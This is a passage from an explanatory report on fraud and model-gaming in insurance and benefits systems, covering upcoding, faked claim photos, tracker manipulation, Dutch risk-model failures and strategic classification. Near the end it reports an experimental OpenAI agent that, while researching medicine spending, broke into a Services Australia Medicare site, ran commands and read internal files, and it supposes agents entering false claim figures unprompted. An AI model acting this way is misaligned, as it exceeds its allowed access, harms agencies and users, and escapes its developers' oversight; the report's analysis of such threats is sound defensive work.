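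The counts may also omit small fraudulent claims. Zurich's detected frauds averaged about £25,000 and Aviva's about £12,700. Yet in a survey of 200 British claims handlers reported by Claims Journal (2024), 93 percent believed that fraudsters concentrate on claims of £501 to £1,000. The handlers could be wrong, and a few large injury claims can raise an average substantially. But insurers have less reason to investigate small claims, so they would probably overlook fraud in them.

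Other published figures are even weaker evidence of actual attacks. EMARKETER's *Some consumers are comfortable using AI to fake claims* cites a survey of stated intentions, in which 36 percent of consumers said they would be at least somewhat likely to edit a claim photograph or document against their insurer's rules. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* (2026), a press release from a company that sells detection software, repeats an estimate that insurance fraud of all kinds, with or without AI, costs American consumers $308.6 billion a year.

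### Medical codes chosen to raise a payment

Health insurers often pay hospitals and doctors according to codes that describe the diagnosis and treatment. Upcoding means choosing a code for a more serious illness or a longer appointment than the patient had. The practice is much older than machine learning. Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner studied American hospitals that treated pneumonia patients under Medicare, the public insurance for older people. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients that hospitals put in the best-paid category rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals and 23 points at for-profit ones.

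Insurers can themselves gain from upcoding. The American government pays private Medicare insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses. In 2020, Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated that the risk scores of private plan members were 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have been in the public scheme. Some of the difference may reflect more thorough recording of real illnesses, so a higher score does not prove intent to deceive.

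An attack on a model exploits the way it makes decisions, unlike a plain false code, which would fool a person who saw only the bill. Suppose an insurer's software flags any clinic that bills more than 60 percent of its appointments as long ones. A clinic that learns this from earlier refusals can bill 59 percent as long, whatever the true share is, and both its individual bills and its total will look normal. The doctor in Finlayson's example similarly exploits a model by wording a record to lower a patient's opioid risk score.

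The insurer needs evidence from outside the bill, such as the appointment diary or a call to the patient. Medical records are a weaker check because the clinic writes them too. Making the model less sensitive to small changes would not help, because the codes are valid and the clinic may have changed many of them.

### False readings from cars and fitness trackers

Some car insurers set prices using a phone app or a small device in the car that records speed, braking and the time of each trip. Some life and health insurers reward customers for walking more.

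Customers can often manipulate what a sensor records without tampering with the model. In 2015 the artists Tega Brain and Surya Mattu showed in their project *Unfit Bits* that attaching a fitness tracker to a metronome or a power drill makes it count steps. The insurer receives only the step count, so it can't see how the steps were produced. Similarly, a driver whose insurer tracks driving by phone can leave the phone at home on nights when they intend to speed.

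Drivers' apps often show a score after each trip. A dishonest customer can learn from this feedback which tricks work, just as a loan applicant can learn from a lender's reasons for a refusal. Insurers can detect some of these tricks by comparing sensors. If the satellite position shows a car slowing from 60 km/h to a stop in three seconds, the motion sensor should record hard braking of about 5.6 metres per second squared. But someone who controls the phone could falsify both readings, and comparing them does not reveal trips that the phone did not record. The car's mileage at its yearly inspection is better evidence. If the car has covered 12,000 kilometres and the app has recorded 7,000, the insurer can ask the customer to explain the difference.

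Little public evidence shows how often customers falsify tracker readings, and a small discount may not be worth the trouble. Lying on the application form is better documented. LBC reports that Aviva detected more than 105,000 fraudulent applications in 2025, over five times its number of suspect claims. A growing proportion involved ghost brokers, who sell invalid or manipulated policies over social media. The buyer may be a victim of the attack, because ghost brokers' customers are often young drivers who discover only later that they are uninsured.

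### Checks that do not depend on the model

*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), an interview study, found that merchants face an unequal burden of proof because faking a photograph costs almost nothing and disproving one takes time. It recommends shared databases and checks that connect the digital evidence to the physical object. Insurers can make that connection in several ways.

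An insurer can require customers to take photographs inside its app, which opens the camera directly and doesn't accept stored pictures. It can also ask for a short video from an angle chosen at random. Several views are harder to fake consistently than one. In the refund test, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy, averaged over fake and genuine photographs, rose from 72.0 to 82.3 percent when it saw several pictures of the same item. A fraudster can still photograph a screen showing a fake, or feed false video into the app, as in attacks on remote identity checks.

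Pictures can be signed to show their origin, like the signed scans in hospitals. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or phone attaches a digital signature when it takes a picture, and editing software can add a record of each change. A valid signature shows where the file came from but not that the scene was real. A missing signature proves little, because many phones do not sign pictures and some messaging services remove the signature and edit record. An insurer that rejected every unsigned picture would mainly disadvantage customers with older phones.

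Insurers can also keep their own record of a car's condition. The Institutes describes a commercial system that photographs cars from many angles and stores a digital fingerprint of the images. The description is promotional, but the principle is sound because the owner does not control the earlier pictures. The system helps only if someone scanned the car before the claim.

Physical inspection is the strongest check but also the slowest. If an inspection costs €100, it makes sense for a €10,000 claim, but for a €900 claim it costs a ninth of the claim's value. If the insurer inspects only large claims, fraudsters can also avoid inspection by keeping their claims below the limit. Random audits of small claims make this less certain to work. Suppose the insurer inspects 200 of 10,000 small claims, at a cost of €20,000. If 2 percent of claims are false, it will find about four frauds and delay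 about 196 honest customers.

The savings from catching those four frauds would not cover the cost of the audit, and a 2 percent chance of inspection is a weak deterrent. A fraudster who thinks only about money would still expect to gain unless getting caught cost at least 49 times what the fraud would bring in. The audit is mainly useful because it measures fraud without relying on a detector. But four frauds among 200 claims would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.5 to 5 percent, so the insurer would need to combine several years of audits or inspect more claims to narrow that range.

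Delay can harm a customer who needs the car for work. An insurer can reduce this harm by paying for a hire car during an inspection, or by paying the undisputed part of the claim at once. It should also treat a detector's warning as a reason to request more evidence, because at the rates measured for ForgeLens, most of the people the detector flags would be honest.

### What insurance supervisors ask

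EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (August 2025) explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, and creates no new requirements. It excludes systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, such as those that price life and health insurance, so it mainly concerns uses such as claims handling, fraud detection and car insurance pricing. Burning Cost (2026), a blog for pricing specialists, concludes that traditional regression models probably fall outside the Opinion's definition of AI, while newer methods such as XGBoost fall inside it. Under the Opinion, insurers must manage the risks of mathematical models in either case.

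EIOPA expects insurers to define suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for their AI systems, including those they buy, and to maintain those levels throughout each system's life. The effort should be proportionate to the system's possible impact. EIOPA also expects insurers to test connections to other AI systems and have fall-back plans. The systems should resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, for example through data poisoning or adversarial attacks.

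That wording comes from Article 15 of the AI Act and fits insurance poorly. The policyholder is a party to the contract, and an AI-generated image of a dent, like an invented salary on a loan application, may not exploit any vulnerability in the model. An insurer could follow this paragraph of the Opinion closely and still pay false claims. An annex, which is only illustrative, gives a broader example of what to document, including how well a model withstands "manipulation attacks", whoever carries them out. Insurance Europe, the industry association, had objected to the draft Opinion over its cost and scope. Two years after publication of the final version, EIOPA plans to examine how supervisors apply it.

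US states supervise insurers, and their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. About half of the states had issued a version of it by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme that covers governance, testing and outside suppliers, and should assess properties including robustness where appropriate. The bulletin also mentions unauthorised access to models, but it mainly addresses inaccurate or unfairly discriminatory decisions and sets no test for AI-generated evidence.

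In October 2024, New York's financial regulator issued guidance on how its existing cybersecurity rules apply to AI. It discusses deepfakes mainly as a way to trick employees or get past login checks. False claims fall mostly under older fraud laws, and many states require insurers to report suspected fraud to a state bureau.

State rules on prompt payment limit how long an insurer can investigate. California normally gives insurers 40 days to accept or deny a claim after the customer has supplied proof, and an insurer that needs longer has to explain why in writing. An insurer that usually pays small claims within minutes can therefore take a week to inspect one when it has a reason to.

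## Attacks and false accusations in social security

A benefits agency, like an insurer, pays people largely on evidence that they supply themselves. An insured driver can usually wait a week for the money, but a benefits claimant who has to wait may be unable to pay the rent. Agencies can lose billions to criminals if their defences are weak, but several have ruined honest people with harsh ones.

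### From the claim to the recovery of money

Suppose a man loses his job and applies online for unemployment benefit. The agency first checks his identity, often with the kind of face and document check that criminals have used deepfakes to pass at banks. It then compares his answers with his employer's records to decide whether he is eligible. A model gives each claim a risk score, and an investigator examines the claims with the highest scores. If the investigator concludes that the agency has paid him too much, the agency reclaims the money, sometimes by deducting it from his later benefits.

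Organised groups mainly attack the identity check. They file claims in the names of people who may not know, and choose answers that make those people look eligible. During the pandemic, American states were paying millions of new claims under great pressure, and a programme for the self-employed at first took applicants' word for their past earnings. In September 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated that between $100 billion and $135 billion of the unemployment benefits paid between April 2020 and May 2023 was lost to fraud, or 11 to 15 percent of the total.

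The Labor Department's inspector general had found $45.6 billion in suspicious payments by looking at only a few warning signs, such as Social Security numbers that belonged to dead people or that claimants had used in several states. The same office's figure of $191 billion is larger than the fraud estimate because it includes honest mistakes. Comparing claims between states would have exposed many of the frauds without machine learning.

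Individual claimants usually act under their own names. A warehouse worker might leave out a weekend job or say that his partner has moved out. He files only one claim, so he has little chance to experiment, although a weekly form gives him some. Insiders can bypass the checks. In Michigan, a contract worker at the unemployment agency used her access to release payments that its fraud controls had stopped, in a scheme that cost about $3.8 million. A more accurate risk score would not have prevented this, because she could override it.

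AI agents, the newest addition to the list, can break into an agency's systems while doing a task for someone who never asked them to break in, as one did in Australia in 2026.

Agencies struggle to recover money from organised groups, who move it and disappear. By May 2023 American states had recovered only about $1.2 billion of fraudulent pandemic benefits. Agencies can recover money much more easily from people who stay at the same address and depend on them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and treated any mismatch with their fortnightly reports as a debt. The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$750 million of that.

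### Why most flags are wrong when fraud is rare

Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 4,500 fraudulent claims and 19,900 honest ones, so only about 18 percent of the flagged claims are fraudulent.

Now suppose the fraudsters learn what the detector looks for, and it catches only 60 percent of their claims. The agency can lower the score at which the detector flags a claim until it again catches 90 percent, but it will then flag more honest claims too. If the share of honest claims flagged rises to 6 percent, that is 59,700 claims, and only 7 percent of all flagged claims are fraudulent.

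An investigator looks at each flagged claim before anyone is accused. But investigators make mistakes, particularly if they trust the machine too readily. For the last two columns of the table, we assume that they recognise every real fraud and clear 95 percent of the honest people who were flagged.

| Situation | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Flags that are right | Honest people accused | Accusations that are false |
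|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fraudsters adapt | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% | 995 | 18% |
| After they adapt | 3,000 | 19,900 | 13% | 995 | 25% |
| After the agency lowers its threshold | 4,500 | 59,700 | 7% | 2,985 | 40% |

An agency that reported only its detection rate would show a full recovery, from 60 back to 90 percent, but not that it was accusing three times as many honest people. If each investigation takes three hours, the agency would also need about 120 full-time investigators, up from about 46 before the change. Without the extra staff, investigators would have less time for each claim and would probably clear a smaller share of honest people.

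The same detector is much more useful during a wave of organised fraud. The lower American estimate implies that 11 percent of claims were fraudulent, assuming fraudulent claims were of average size. At that rate, about 85 percent of the detector's flags would be right. An agency that sets its threshold during a crisis should therefore reset it afterwards.

Even during the pandemic, some agencies flagged far too many people. At the end of 2020, California stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims that fraud-detection software had marked as suspicious. The state's Legislative Analyst later reported that about 600,000 of these claims were legitimate. The legitimate claimants lost their income for weeks or months during a recession.

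### Three Dutch failures

The Dutch childcare benefits affair began with a real attack. In 2013 journalists reported that a gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The losses were probably about €4 million. Politicians demanded stricter controls, and the tax administration, which also paid childcare benefits, treated many ordinary families as suspects.

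From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the model treated a foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The model was only one part of the failure, because investigators also suspected whole groups at once. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that, in one case, they stopped payments to 232 families because they suspected the agency that had arranged the families' childminders. Parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves often had to repay the entire benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros.

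Families lost their homes and jobs, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data about applicants' nationality.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a risk model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the model and its training data, and published their analysis in 2023. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including 54 from caseworkers' subjective judgements. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. The city had trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations, so it could learn only from people officials had already chosen to investigate.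 If investigators had looked mainly at single mothers, they would have found most of their cases among them, whatever the true rate among other people.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with a model called Smart Check, which *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described in 2025. The model used only 15 pieces of information, excluded nationality and sex, and was trained on about 3,400 earlier investigations. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, so the developers reweighted the training examples, which reduced the gap. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and was no better than caseworkers at selecting cases to investigate. The city abandoned it that November after spending about half a million euros.

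Amsterdam's experience is the most informative of the three because the city did most of what critics had asked for. It tested for bias, corrected what it found, and ended the pilot when the corrections failed on new applicants. The pilot shows that fairness measured on old cases may not carry over to new ones, though it was too small to show that no such model can work.

### Why failures without an attacker belong in the threat model

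None of these three failures was an attack. Nobody poisoned Rotterdam's training data or altered an application to deceive Smart Check. The gang did attack the benefits system in 2013, but the agency's response caused the harm to the families.

The Dutch cases still bear on the threat model, because a defence against fraud depends on assumptions about who the attackers are. The tax administration in effect treated every parent in certain groups as an attacker, and it gave almost no weight to the harm of a false accusation. Under the equation that Raff and colleagues use to judge whether a defence is worthwhile, an agency that sets the cost of an ordinary error near zero will accept almost any number of false flags. The Dutch cases suggest that a false accusation can do more harm than a missed fraud, since a family can lose its home over an accusation, while a missed fraud might cost the state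 a few thousand euros.

A harsh system also gives attackers new opportunities. If an agency stops payments as soon as it suspects somebody, an angry former partner can cut off a claimant's income with an anonymous tip. A biased score also helps organised groups. If the model rates fluent speakers without children as low risk, a group that buys stolen identities will choose those of people who fit that profile. The agency would then spend its time investigating single mothers and have less left to investigate the group.

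Independent evidence can limit both kinds of harm. For example, an agency could look for bank accounts that receive benefits under many names. This check targets the way a fraudulent group collects its money and would flag few honest claimants. Families and hostel residents sometimes share an account, so somebody should still ask the claimants about it before the payments stop.

### Whether the scoring rules should stay secret

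Agencies often refuse to explain their risk models because people could use the explanation to avoid detection. A Dutch court examined this argument in the case of SyRI, a system that combined tax, housing, debt and other records from different parts of government to flag people for possible fraud. The government used SyRI in selected, mostly poor neighbourhoods. It would not reveal the model or the indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour.

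On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that preventing benefit fraud is a legitimate aim, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. They also objected that the law did not require the government to tell people it had flagged them, which people would need to know to dispute a flag. The judgment did not order agencies to publish every indicator, so it left open how much they can keep secret.

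Secrecy protects the agency less than it may seem. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that information about a model can leak, and that outsiders can often work out its rules from its decisions. This favours the attackers agencies fear most. A group with 500 stolen identities can file 500 slightly different claims and see which ones the agency pays. Secrecy therefore mainly keeps the rules from people like the warehouse worker, who gets only one decision.

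The agencies' argument is still sound for some indicators. If an agency announced that it investigates any bank account with claims under more than five names, groups would use five names per account. Publishing that limit would hardly help an honest claimant. But if the agency stops someone's payments because an account exceeds the limit, it can tell them that other claims use the same account, and they can then explain, for example, that the account belongs to a hostel.

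An accused person needs the reasons for the decision in their own case more than they need the whole model. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in February 2025, after a phone company refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit score. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or authority must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

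Publishing old versions is another compromise. In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained earlier versions of the risk model that France's family benefits agency used, while the agency withheld the current one. Researchers could then test the old versions for bias. Publishing old versions protects the current indicators only if the agency changes them substantially between versions.

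### What the theory of gaming adds

Hardt and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could remain accurate even if everybody knew how it worked. They describe a game with two moves. A decision-maker publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. Each person then sees the rule and may change their record from x to y at a cost c(x, y). They choose the record Δ(x) that brings them the most after costs:

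Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance instead of refusal is worth 2 points, so people change their record only if it costs less than 2. The decision-maker knows this and chooses the rule that maximises

Pr [ h(x) = f(Δ(x)) ],

where h(x) is the correct decision about the person's original record. In the loan example, the thief had a fixed budget for forged papers. Here the value of the benefit sets the limit on what someone will spend.

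Suppose a city wants to pay €350 to people whose back pain is bad enough to need at least six physiotherapy appointments a year, and each unnecessary appointment costs a claimant €100 in fees and lost time. If the city publishes a threshold of six appointments, anybody who needs three or more will gain by booking the rest, because three extra appointments cost €300. If it raises the threshold to nine, people who need six will still gain by booking three more, but those who need five would have to spend €400 and won't bother. The city then pays everyone who qualifies and nobody else, even though the rule is public.

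The people who need six appointments pay for this accuracy, because they have to spend €300 on unnecessary treatment to get a grant of €350. Somebody paid by the hour might lose €150 for each appointment. That person would have to spend €450, so they would give up a grant to which they are entitled. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) cites several studies that found this kind of effect, in which a rule that is harder to game also burdens people more and treats them less fairly.

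Hardt and colleagues proved that a near-optimal rule is easy to compute if the costs are separable, which roughly means that each record has a price that does not depend on where the person started. This fits the appointments, since adding them costs money and cancelling them is free. It does not fit a claimant who could move to another town, because moving costs money in both directions. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* criticises the assumption for this reason. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues showed that even a reasonable approximation to the best rule is probably too hard to compute.

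They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong. An agency will know even less about its claimants' costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) shows how a decision-maker can learn a good rule without that knowledge, by changing the rule over many rounds and observing how people respond. This is reasonable for a spam filter, but a benefits agency that did it would be experimenting with people's incomes.

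The theory is most useful to agencies for the distinction between gaming and real improvement, which its basic model leaves out. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as behaviour that breaks no rules but brings an unintended advantage, which separates it from fraud. In their example, a school favours children from homes with many books, so parents fill the attic with books nobody reads. The model counts every change as gaming because the correct decision depends only on the original record. But parents who bought the books and read them to their children might improve the children's education.

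Suppose a benefits agency uses a risk score that rises when claimants report their earnings late. If the agency tells claimants this, more of them will report on time, and it will make fewer wrong payments. Their scores will fall because the risk has fallen. If the score instead rises when claimants report a change of address, some who learn this will stop reporting moves. Their scores will also fall, but the agency's records will become less accurate.

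An agency therefore has good reason to publish an indicator when disclosure improves the behaviour the agency cares about. If disclosure would make an indicator useless or harmful, the agency should ask whether it was ever fair to hold that indicator against people. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in 2020 that doing so requires causal knowledge, which a model trained only on correlations does not have.

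### An attacker that was not a person

Services Australia runs Centrelink, the country's benefits programme, and Medicare, its public health insurance. The national audit office, ANAO, says the agency holds data on about 27.5 million people. In June 2026 an agent built by OpenAI broke into the Services Australia website that publishes Medicare statistics. The site is separate from the systems that hold individual claims, and the agent did not attack an AI model, but the incident is still a good test of such an agency's assumptions about its attackers.

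OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release. It had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare site and found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file.

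OpenAI's accounts differ on whether the model accessed credentials, which are passwords or keys to other systems. OpenAI first told the agency by email that it had no evidence of this, but later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved, in a public statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). In both accounts, it reported no sign of access to individual patients' records. The later account is probably more accurate, since the company had had more time to investigate and no reason to exaggerate.

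A security team that ranks threats by motive would have put this site near the bottom of its list, because a criminal cannot sell a figure for average spending on skin cream and a foreign spy could probably find better targets. But the agent needed that figure to finish its task, which gave it enough reason to target the site, and the threat of prison could not deter it. A threat model that includes agents therefore has to cover what they can reach while doing ordinary work, because their goals may be harmless and almost impossible to predict.

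The technical part of a threat model written for human attackers would have been more useful. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A human tester could have found the same weakness, and the same repair stops both human and AI intruders. Assuming a human attacker mainly distorts an agency's judgement of which systems are worth testing.

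Services Australia's weakest point was detection. It learned of the breach only because OpenAI, whose AI had broken in, reported it, which a criminal would not have done. OpenAI noted the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review that followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It emailed a public address for security tips 29 days later. Services Australia's staff opened the email after about 36 hours and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the email.

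OpenAI told the committee that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had acted against its intentions. It now monitors models in real time during training, and reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but it depends on the developer's own monitoring and willingness to report.

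Kwon and a representative of Anthropic, a rival developer, both supported a legal duty to report. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes the government's announcement in November that it would create this duty, along with an AI safety regulator, in legislation planned for 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that officials are also considering a crime of "failure to prevent", for developers who do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. This would direct the threat of punishment at developers, who can respond to it. It would do little about an agent that an unknown person runs on a downloaded model, so agencies still have to find intrusions themselves.

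An agent can also enter false information in a claim without being told to, like the loan applicant's agent that found false entries that worked. If the warehouse worker's agent enters a false rent this way, the agency will see only a false statement under his name and might accuse him of a fraud he knew nothing about. The agency could reduce this risk by showing claimants the final figures and asking them to confirm each one. If a figure is still wrong, an investigator could ask to see the claimant's instructions to the agent before deciding that he lied.
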